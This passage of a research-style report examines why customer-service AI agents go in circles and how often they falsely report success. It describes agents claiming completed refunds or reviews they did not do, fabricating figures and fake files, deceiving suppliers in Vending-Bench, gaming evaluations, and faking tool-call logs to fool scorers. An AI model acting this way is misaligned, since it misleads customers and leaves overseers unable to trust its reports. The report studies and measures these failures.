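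No one seems to have published a rerun of the original test on the leading models of 2026. All 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested are now old, so the 39 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for a service bot that runs on a current model.

### How earlier errors cause new ones

A failed suggestion also stays in the context, where it can affect later replies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

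If a model gets each step right with a fixed probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which this falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If accuracy stays at 99 percent per step, a model has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Most of the models were nearly perfect on their first step, but even the best one in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

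To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with varying mixtures of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, which suggests that length alone does some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models handled the length better but not the errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, got worse.

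Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that a model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. A similar process causes text loops.

The researchers also looked for this pattern in failed runs from three tests of AI agents. They estimate that it appeared in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48 percent on ALFWorld (a simulated household). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates come from reading descriptions of each failure, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgment.

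Reasoning before each answer solved the problem in the number task. In reasoning mode, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Their reasoning never referred to the earlier answers.

Yet the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the number task, every turn provides what the model needs for the next step, so it can ignore its old mistakes. When instructions are split across turns, important details arrive late, and the model has to revise an answer it has already given. Support conversations are closer to the second situation, because customers also tend to supply details bit by bit.

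### Repeating a failed tool call

An agent can also go in circles out of the customer's sight, by repeating a failed tool call. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests agents with tools that change partway through a task. In one case, Qwen 3.6 27B had successfully used a tool to search for files, but after a change the tool returned only empty lists. The agent kept calling it with small variations, reasoning, for instance, that the file name might end in a number. Its reasoning never included the possibility that the tool had stopped working.

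How often this happens depends on how the agent plans. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash answered questions by searching databases and documents. When it chose one step at a time, it repeated a call with identical arguments in 30 to 45 percent of tasks. When it planned all its calls in advance, the rate was 1.9 percent on one set of questions and 5.9 percent on the other. A single repeat was enough to count, which means many of these tasks were not endless loops.

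Weaker models seem more prone to going in circles. *SciAgentGym* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems, reports that Qwen3-VL-8B made an average of 16.6 tool calls per problem and solved 23 percent of them, while GPT-5 made 3.4 calls and solved 41 percent. However, the overall correlation between the number of calls and success was weak, at −0.18.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) offers a way to recognize a loop as it happens. It counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same situation at least twice. Agents repeated steps in 159 of 334 household, map-reading and cooking tasks, and failed 135 of those 159. In the failed map-reading tasks, 88 percent of the agents' steps were repeated. Repetition is therefore a useful warning, but in 24 tasks agents repeated steps and still succeeded.

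Agents can also give up too soon. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) examined failed runs with unreliable tools. In 48.6 percent of these runs, the agent kept making calls after the first error without recovering, and in 26.7 percent it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. A rule that forbids second attempts would make agents stop early more often, since a tool may fail once and then work.

Most of these tests don't involve customers, but *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports results from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that also simulates customer service. In one trial, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini failed 11 tasks. Only one of those failures came from a repetitive loop, while in four others the agent never tried the right fix. Eleven failures are too few to give more than a rough guide, but they suggest that a bot often fails a customer without going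 in circles.

The same tests show why it is hard to clear old mistakes out of a support conversation. In the number task, models did better when the researchers removed older turns, because the task required only the latest total. On τ²-bench, a method that removed the agent's own turns solved no tasks, because those turns contained the results of its tool calls. A more careful method that sometimes reset the conversation solved 48 percent, compared with 53 percent for the unmodified agent. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

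### Breakdowns in a simulated shop

A much longer test shows how one false belief can start a loop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI-testing company Andon Labs, put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods by email and set its own prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

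Every model had runs that collapsed, and the cause was usually the same. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told a helper program to put them in the machine. But the goods could arrive later in the day, in which case the helper reported an error. Instead of checking again later, as a person would have, the agents looked for some other explanation.

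Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average result, but in its shortest run it declared the business closed, although the simulation had no way to close it. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and never found out that the goods had come. It sent the supplier daily demands, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

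OpenAI's o3-mini got stuck in a loop much like those customers encounter in support conversations. After a similar mistake about a delivery, it began writing tool calls as ordinary text instead of using the correct format. It kept generating messages that it was moving on to the next day, about 1,300 in all, but the simulation did not advance.

Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up on its business, but eventually reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox throughout the loop and noticed that its date was later than the failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and resumed selling.

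Backlund and Petersson examined whether the agents broke down because their context was full. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Across nine models, the correlation between the day this space filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. The researchers concluded that a growing context can't be the only explanation for the breakdowns.

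The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its context filled up. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. A separate experiment with GPT-4o mini is more informative. Agents with 60,000 tokens of history did worse than those with 10,000, so a long context may do harm, but the agents with 10,000 tokens also deteriorated. The mistaken belief about deliveries is still the best explanation for how the breakdowns began.

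Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. GPT-6 Astra now leads the benchmark's leaderboard with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, with a margin of about $1,100. That margin makes it very unlikely that any of the five runs collapsed in the first weeks, as many did in 2025.

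Progress has not been steady, however. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, and all three new models deceived their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. The scores measure only money, so they can't show how often an agent still goes in circles for a few days before recovering.

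### What customers report

Customers complained about going in circles before service bots ran on language models. In 2021, the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, surveyed more than 10,000 of its panel members. RetailTrends' *Chatbots geven slechte antwoorden* (2021) reports that just over 40 percent had dealt with a chatbot, and two thirds of those were not positive about it. The most common complaint was that the bot gave no answer. Some people also said they kept going in circles, but the article gives no percentage for this. The survey came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so nearly all of these bots must have been scripted.

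The CFPB's 2023 review of chatbots in American banking contains similar complaints, including the one from the person who had no account and was repeatedly told to log in. The review came out soon after ChatGPT's release, so most of the complaints probably concern scripted bots, although customers rarely know what kind of program they are using. The complaints show that doom loops happened and what they were like, but not how common they were, because people who got a quick answer had no reason to complain.

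In a more recent Consumentenbond survey, nearly 90 percent of respondents said they often got stuck in a digital loop and couldn't reach a human employee, according to a De Ondernemer article that appears to date from 2026. The article doesn't give the survey's date, sample or question wording.

If the Consumentenbond asked only dissatisfied users, and their share was the same as in 2021, "nearly 90 percent" would be about 60 percent of chatbot users and about a quarter of the whole panel. The statement also combines two problems, getting stuck and being unable to reach staff, and respondents may have answered separate questions about them. The figure is evidence of widespread frustration, but it doesn't give the share of conversations that end in a loop.

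It also doesn't separate scripted bots from those that run on language models. Hamstra told De Ondernemer that many products sold as AI chatbots still use fixed question-and-answer pairs, so even customers who know the product's name may not know how it works. The Facebook case is unusual because the bot's invented case number and later admission suggest that it ran on a language model.

Dutch regulators also report a growing number of complaints about customer service chatbots, according to Haisma's article for the broadcaster EO, *Waarom zijn chatbots bij de klantenservice zo irritant*. The bots may have become worse, or more companies may just be using them. Company logs could help settle the question, but Hamstra has found that companies rarely analyze what customers ask their bots.

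## How often AI agents report success falsely

Customers rarely complain about a false report of success while they still believe it, so surveys and complaint files are poor evidence of how common these reports are. Researchers measure their frequency mostly in simulations, where they can compare the agent's report with the record or with the log of its actions.

### How τ²-bench scores a conversation

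Most of the evidence on customer service comes from *τ²-bench*, the successor to τ-bench. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents, released it in 2025. It simulates a shop, an airline and a telecom provider. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The shop's agent must follow a written policy and has 13 tools, six that only read the database and seven that can change it.

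A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions describe who the customer is and what they want, and it gives the agent this information as the conversation goes on. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced, so the agent gains nothing by claiming success. *τ²-bench* can also check other things, such as what the agent told the customer. For the shop and the airline, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the database is right and the customer has received all the required information.

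In the telecom tasks, by contrast, the customer has a simulated phone with 30 tools for actions such as switching off airplane mode. The agent has to guide the customer through the repair, and a program then checks the result, such as whether the phone has service.

Simulated customers also make mistakes, so some failed conversations may be their fault. *τ²-bench* reports an error rate of 40 percent for the simulated customers in τ-bench's shop tasks, with critical errors in 12 percent. In the new telecom tasks, the rates were 16 and 6 percent.

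### False success in simulated customer service

Advani, whose study included the earlier example of the missing $686 refund, collected 9,876 conversations from the public *τ²-bench* leaderboard. The conversations involved eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 conversations and failed in 1,730. Advani labeled 616 of the failures as false success, 753 as honest failure and 361 as ambiguous.

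False success thus made up 36 percent of failures. Its share of all conversations is much lower, because most conversations succeeded:

P(false success) = P(failure) × P(false success | failure) = 0.175 × 0.356 ≈ 0.062

About 6 percent of all conversations ended in false success, 8 percent in honest failure and 4 percent ambiguously. The results differed greatly between the three businesses.

| Business | Conversations | Failed | False success as a share of failures | False success as a share of all conversations |
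|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The telecom figure may be low because customers can see on their own phones whether a repair has worked, although 15 cases in one business are weak evidence. The airline and shop figures are more relevant to a company whose bot handles refunds and order changes.

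These numbers also give a rough estimate of how often a bot's claim of success is false. If every successful conversation ended with such a claim, 616 of 8,762 claims of success were false, or 7 percent. For the airline and the shop alone, the share was about 12 percent. The share would be higher if some successful conversations ended in a correct refusal instead.

False success accounted for 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2, 30 to 35 percent for the two Claude models, and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. These shares don't show which model would mislead the most customers, because that also depends on how often each model fails. A model that fails 5 percent of the time and claims success in 79 percent of those cases misleads about 4 percent of customers, while one that fails 40 percent of the time and claims success in 13 percent of those cases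 misleads about 5 percent. A model's share can also be low simply because most of its failures were in telecom.

The conversations cover relatively few tasks. The standard version of *τ²-bench* has only 279, so if the leaderboard entries used that version, each task appears about 35 times. A few difficult tasks could account for many of the 616 cases.

### What the labels capture

Advani's program labeled each failed conversation by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. It labeled the conversation a false success if it found only phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and an honest failure if it found only phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". If it found both kinds or neither, it labeled the conversation ambiguous.

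An agent can fail a task and still describe its actions truthfully. Suppose a customer has two orders and asks to cancel the older one. The agent cancels the newer one by mistake and writes, "Your order from Tuesday has been cancelled." The message accurately describes the change, but the program labels the conversation false success because the agent cancelled the wrong order. The same happens if the agent truthfully reports a change that the policy forbids. It can also happen if the agent makes every change correctly but omits a price the customer needed to know.

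All of these failures are less deceptive than a false claim that a refund was issued. A customer who carefully reads the message about Tuesday's order can spot the mistake.

The search patterns are also loose. The published version treats the words "has been" as a claim of completion wherever they appear, so an agent that ended a failed conversation with "It has been a pleasure" would count as claiming success. The patterns for honest failure include "I am sorry" and "Shall I proceed?", but an agent that asks whether to proceed has not admitted failure. The conversation may have ended before it acted.

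Other features of the method make the count too low. If an agent falsely confirms a refund and the customer says thanks, the last message may be only "You're welcome", which the method counts as ambiguous. If all 361 ambiguous cases were false successes, the share of false successes among all conversations would rise from 6 to 10 percent. The method also ignores false statements in conversations that reached the right result. Advani cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that 27 to 78 percent of successes on τ-bench involved a breach of procedure, a category that includes invented communications.

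To check the labels, Advani had people read 200 of the failed conversations in full, 100 labeled false success and 100 labeled honest failure. They agreed with the program on 92 of the false successes and 91 of the honest failures. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the reader considered the case ambiguous. If the 92 percent held for all 616 conversations labeled false success, about 567 labels would be correct, which is still close to 6 percent of all conversations.

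This check shows that the phrases usually match how a person would read the ending. But the readers could choose only between false success, honest failure and ambiguous, with no category for a truthful report of the wrong action. The sample also left out the cases the program had found ambiguous. The 6 percent is therefore a fair estimate of how often an agent ended a failed conversation as if it had succeeded, but the share with an outright false statement about the record could be lower or higher.

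### Success reports in AppWorld

Advani's second dataset comes from AppWorld, a set of test tasks in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping on a person's behalf. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" in a database, so identifying its claim doesn't depend on wording. Test programs check whether it did the task. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8 percent.

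This figure comes from old models and a selected part of the data. Advani started with 8,190 runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier. The runs used four agent designs. Two never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them. In the other two, 1,042 runs stopped without writing anything, and Advani excluded these too. If we count those 1,042 runs as failures in which the agent made no claim, the share of false success falls from 76 to about 49 percent.

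The same data look worse from the user's side, because 71 percent of the 2,014 success reports from the two remaining designs were false. Agents also reported a higher share of their failures as successes on the easiest tasks (88 percent) than on the hardest (70 percent). These results show that false success is not just a product of Advani's search phrases, but they don't give a rate for service bots in 2026.

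### Overclaiming in file reviews

An agent can also misreport the work behind a result. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. An agent that reports work its log shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened, is overclaiming even if its conclusions are right.

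Each of the five tasks gave the agent a collection of files to review. The agent had to turn a software team's backlog into a plan, check a set of mathematical proofs, carry out a security audit, review infrastructure settings, or decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the tools worked, and the files fit within every model's context. The researchers also asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

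The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program then checked the logs and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agents' reports on these incomplete reviews with the list of untouched files and sorted them into three groups:

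- Admission: the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything (152 runs, or 19.6 percent).
- Omission: the agent did not mention the gap but did not claim full coverage either (213 runs, or 27.5 percent).
- Overclaim: the agent explicitly claimed a complete review (409 runs, or 52.8 percent).

Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and overclaims as misleading. By that measure, 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews and 55 percent of all reviews were misleading. Counting omissions affects how the models compare. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, the lowest share of any model. But it did not mention the gap in 54 others, so its misleading share was 76 percent, well above Claude Opus 5's 59 percent.

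GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest misleading share, 96 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient model in its family. A company might want those qualities in a model for a service bot.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects, such as a security flaw, in each collection to see whether skipping files mattered. Agents that touched every file missed 32 percent of the defects. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42 percent, and those that claimed to have reviewed more than they had missed 58 percent.

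Agents reported 83 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2 percent when they hadn't, so the false claim itself doesn't make an agent miss a defect. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, at 77 percent, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But anyone reading those reports would know that some files still needed checking.

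In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required some agents to hand parts of the review to helper agents and forbade others to do so. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but 83 to 100 percent of those that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other kinds of work. They used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

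The closest equivalent to the file reviews in customer service is a bot that says it has checked something, such as two years of invoices or every order on an account. A customer can't see the log, and the results make it plausible that a bot would skip part of a long check without mentioning it. The results are less informative about refunds and cancellations, because a refund may take a single tool call whose result appears in the bot's context, while a file the agent never opens produces no result that could signal a problem. The file reviews also had no customer asking follow-up questions and no staff member who could take over.

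### Broken tools and missing files

A service bot often fails because a tool doesn't work or information is missing. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) created these conditions on purpose. They wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, economics and law, and set up the agents' tools and files so that the agents could not complete the tasks as requested.

The title refers to employees who hide failures from their superiors. Guo and colleagues call an agent's report deceptive if

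Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the log of what happened. The function Φ is 1 if the task appears successful and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality therefore holds only when the report shows success and the log shows failure. Despite the word "deceptive", an agent doesn't need to have intended anything.

Eleven models took the test, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 also served as the judge of all the answers, its own included. The average results were poor in all five types of task:

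| What was wrong | What the agent did | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 63% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without reporting the problem | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 54% |
| There was no tool for downloading a file | Did not report that the download had failed | 72% |
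| The file to download did not exist | Did not report that the download had failed | 61% |

In 45 percent of the tasks with a nonexistent file, the agent created a fake version and passed it off as the real one. Guo and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting the agent as honest if the fake file or the report contained any hint that the content was made up.

In a medical task, an agent searched for the dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log showed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. A customer service bot would do the equivalent if it failed to look up an order and then confidently gave a delivery date.

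Models also behaved inconsistently. GPT-5 always reported the problem when the file didn't exist, but failed to report the problem in 72.5 percent of tasks where the file existed and the agent had no download tool. Guo and colleagues think the first result may reflect OpenAI's specific work against deception, but that work evidently didn't carry over to a very similar situation.

Some of these failures depended on how the researchers phrased the request. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left little room to report a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues retested three of the most deceptive models without this requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent. In another test, telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems lowered the share from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. A company that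 makes its bot fill in a fixed form could therefore be unknowingly encouraging false answers.

The models in this study are now more than a year old, but similar cases still occur. In 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had to answer questions about earnings in a California county. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the agent could not find the figures, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. This is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

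### Figures from the developers

AI developers also publish their own measurements of false reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model, describes using an automated classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The classifier flagged 0.18 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes. On the same training tasks, it flagged 0.59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the oldest models compared, and between 0.16 and 0.30 percent for the more recent ones.

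Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for the exact rates, because Anthropic used the same classifier and tasks for all the models. In a separate audit with simulated users, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and a model could behave differently outside training.

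OpenAI has published a broader measure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI took real coding tasks from its employees and had Sol respond in place of the older model. In about 0.25 percent of tasks, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, a higher rate than for the previous model, GPT-5.5. This category includes making up research results, but also acts such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the rate doesn't isolate false claims of success.

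Developers find much higher rates of false success reports when they look only at failed work. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Anthropic had models summarize coding sessions in which tests were failing and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. If these figures are right, Anthropic's newer models are much better at reporting failures that are obvious from the session.

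Gray Swan, an AI security startup, independently tests even newer models for a related problem: how often they exploit gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't directly measure false claims of success, because a model can exploit a test and openly admit it, or make a false claim without exploiting anything. But they suggest that honesty about unfinished work may still vary a lot between models from different companies.

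### Why the rates differ

Published rates of false success reports range from less than 1 percent to more than 80 percent. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted as false and which cases they included in the total.

| Source | What counts as false | Out of which cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, *τ²-bench* | Last message claims completion, but the task failed | Failed conversations | 36% |
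| Advani, *τ²-bench* | The same | All conversations | 6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent writes "success", but the task failed | Failed runs with a written status | 76% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Agent claims full coverage or hides a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All reviews | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | Agent hides a failure or a switch of source | Tasks with a built-in obstacle | 54–76% |
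| Anthropic | Final report clearly contradicts the agent's actions | Training episodes on shared tasks | 0.18% |

Several of these sources measured Claude Fable 5, and their results varied widely with the method. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.20 percent of the model's training episodes. According to Digital Applied, the model wrote dishonest summaries of 4.6 percent of failed coding sessions. In OverclaimBench, it explicitly overclaimed in 39 percent of all reviews and 74 percent of incomplete ones.

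These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The training episodes presumably include many tasks that the model completed, and the classifier ignores unclear cases. In the coding sessions, the text the model had to summarize included the failing tests. In the file reviews, the model had to keep track of what it had not read, without an error message showing what it had missed. Models may report a failure more reliably when the evidence is in the text they are given, but the tests differed in too many other ways to prove this.

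Evidence from real use is scarce. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 percent of the episodes of misaligned behavior. Because that percentage covers only misaligned episodes, it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

For customer service, Advani's *τ²-bench* figures are the closest match, because they come from conversations about orders, bookings and phone problems. But a company can't assume that 6 percent of its own conversations end in false success, because that share depends on how often its bot fails. Suppose the bot handles 10,000 conversations a month and fails in 5 percent of them because most customers ask easy questions. If 36 percent of the failures end in false success, the bot falsely reports success to 180 customers a month. If it takes on harder requests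 and fails in 20 percent of conversations, the number rises to 720, even with the same 36 percent rate.

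## Why models claim success, and what makes them admit failure

Most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Developers use these tests to compare and improve their models, so they may be favoring models that guess. A similar problem could arise when developers train agents to complete tasks, if falsely reporting success scores higher than admitting failure.

### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

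If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests that reward guessing in this way are one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

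In a review of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and passes only if the repair works. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with made-up details.

The same team gives an example of the effect in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

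Kalai and colleagues recommend subtracting points for errors and telling the model the penalty in the question itself. If an answer is right with probability p and an error costs L points, answering scores on average

p − (1 − p) × L

and "I don't know" scores 0. If L equals t/(1 − t), the average is positive only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence a model needs before it should answer. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, but the 2026 paper has the correct figure.)

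| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough to keep their scores above zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have scored higher. Newer models have since replaced all four.

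### From factual answers to reports of actions

Kalai and colleagues studied factual questions, so applying their argument to a sentence such as "I've issued your refund" is an inference. The parallel is close when a test gives no credit for unfinished work. In τ²-bench, for example, an agent that leaves the database in the wrong state fails the task whether it admits the failure or claims success, so a developer who chose models by that score alone would have no reason to prefer one that admits failure.

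But a bot reporting on its own actions often has better information than a model answering a trivia question. If the refund tool has just returned an error, the chance that the refund went through is close to zero. An accurate grader would give no points for either a false claim of success or an admission of failure, so the bot would gain nothing by making the false claim.

A false claim does pay if the grader sometimes believes it. Suppose the grader accepts false claims with probability q and gives them a full point. When the task has certainly failed, claiming success scores on average

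q − (1 − q) × L

Without a penalty, the expected gain from a false claim is positive whenever q, the chance that the grader misses it, is above zero. With a penalty of 3 points, the gain is positive only when q is above 0.75. A grader that reads only the final message could easily miss more than three quarters of false claims, and even this strict penalty would then fail to discourage them.

### How training can reward work that looks finished

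After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further in a stage called post-training. The model attempts tasks, human raters or automatic graders score the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Suppose a customer wants four orders changed, and the shop's system rejects the last change. One bot reports three changes and one failure, while another says that all four orders were changed. A rater who can't see the order database may prefer the second reply, and training on that rating would make such false claims more common.

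Smyth and colleagues suggest that this kind of scoring may explain why agents claimed to have reviewed files they never opened. They cite earlier studies which found that human raters judged answers more factual when the tone was assertive, and that training on human ratings improved models' persuasiveness more than their accuracy.

They also cite OpenAI's 2025 explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, because OpenAI had access to the training process, but it concerns a single model.

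Smyth and colleagues cite three sources from 2026 with similar findings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found signs that this kind of training can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, including cases where models put completing the task ahead of honesty. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt described agents that oversell incomplete work, which he called pursuing "apparent success". METR, which tests AI systems, reported more cheating on its hardest tasks and cases where models invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

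METR's finding fits the theory, because a harder task takes more work to complete, while claiming success takes no extra effort. But hard tasks also give an agent more chances to misunderstand what happened, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that training rewarded false claims.

A grader that reads the agent's log should be harder to fool than one that reads only its final message, as long as the agent can't tamper with the log. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that some of the agents expected the test's scorer to inspect their logs and tried ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Most service bots have far less freedom than these agents did, but a company should still keep the bot's log where the bot can't write to it.

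Training could also produce false claims without fooling any grader. Suppose a developer trains a bot only on shops whose refund tool always works. In every example, the bot calls the tool and then tells the customer that the refund has gone through. Both "report a refund after issuing one" and "report a refund after calling the tool" fit these examples, so the bot might learn the second rule and report a refund even when the tool returns an error. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations.

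The two explanations suggest different remedies. If graders are accepting false claims, they need access to the log or the record. If the training tasks are too easy, developers need to include some that the model fails. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

They also point out that many training methods give the whole attempt a single score. Even a grader that reads the entire log may reward a successful attempt that includes a false statement. Scoring each step separately could avoid this, but someone would then have to judge every step.

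### When the model misses or ignores a failure

Some false claims may have simpler causes and could occur even if training never rewarded them. A bot might treat "request accepted" as proof that a refund has reached the customer's bank, or send a cancellation request without checking whether the order was cancelled.

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents often overlook the importance of errors. A message such as "file not found" may be one short line among many tool results, with no instruction on how to respond. The agent may treat it as minor, continue as if the tool had worked, and make up plausible information to replace what is missing.

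Models can produce such details even if their training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Under certain assumptions about how a model learns from text, they prove roughly that

rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong before post-training. The full version of this bound subtracts two terms that are usually small.

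Likewise, a bot can get a customer's new case number right only if a tool or the customer has supplied it.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with clearer instructions helps test whether agents simply fail to notice errors. The instructions sharply reduced unreported failures, although the tools were just as broken. In many cases, then, the models had enough information to report the failure but did so only when told to. The instructions may also have made them check the tool results more carefully, so the experiment doesn't fully distinguish ignoring a failure from overlooking it.

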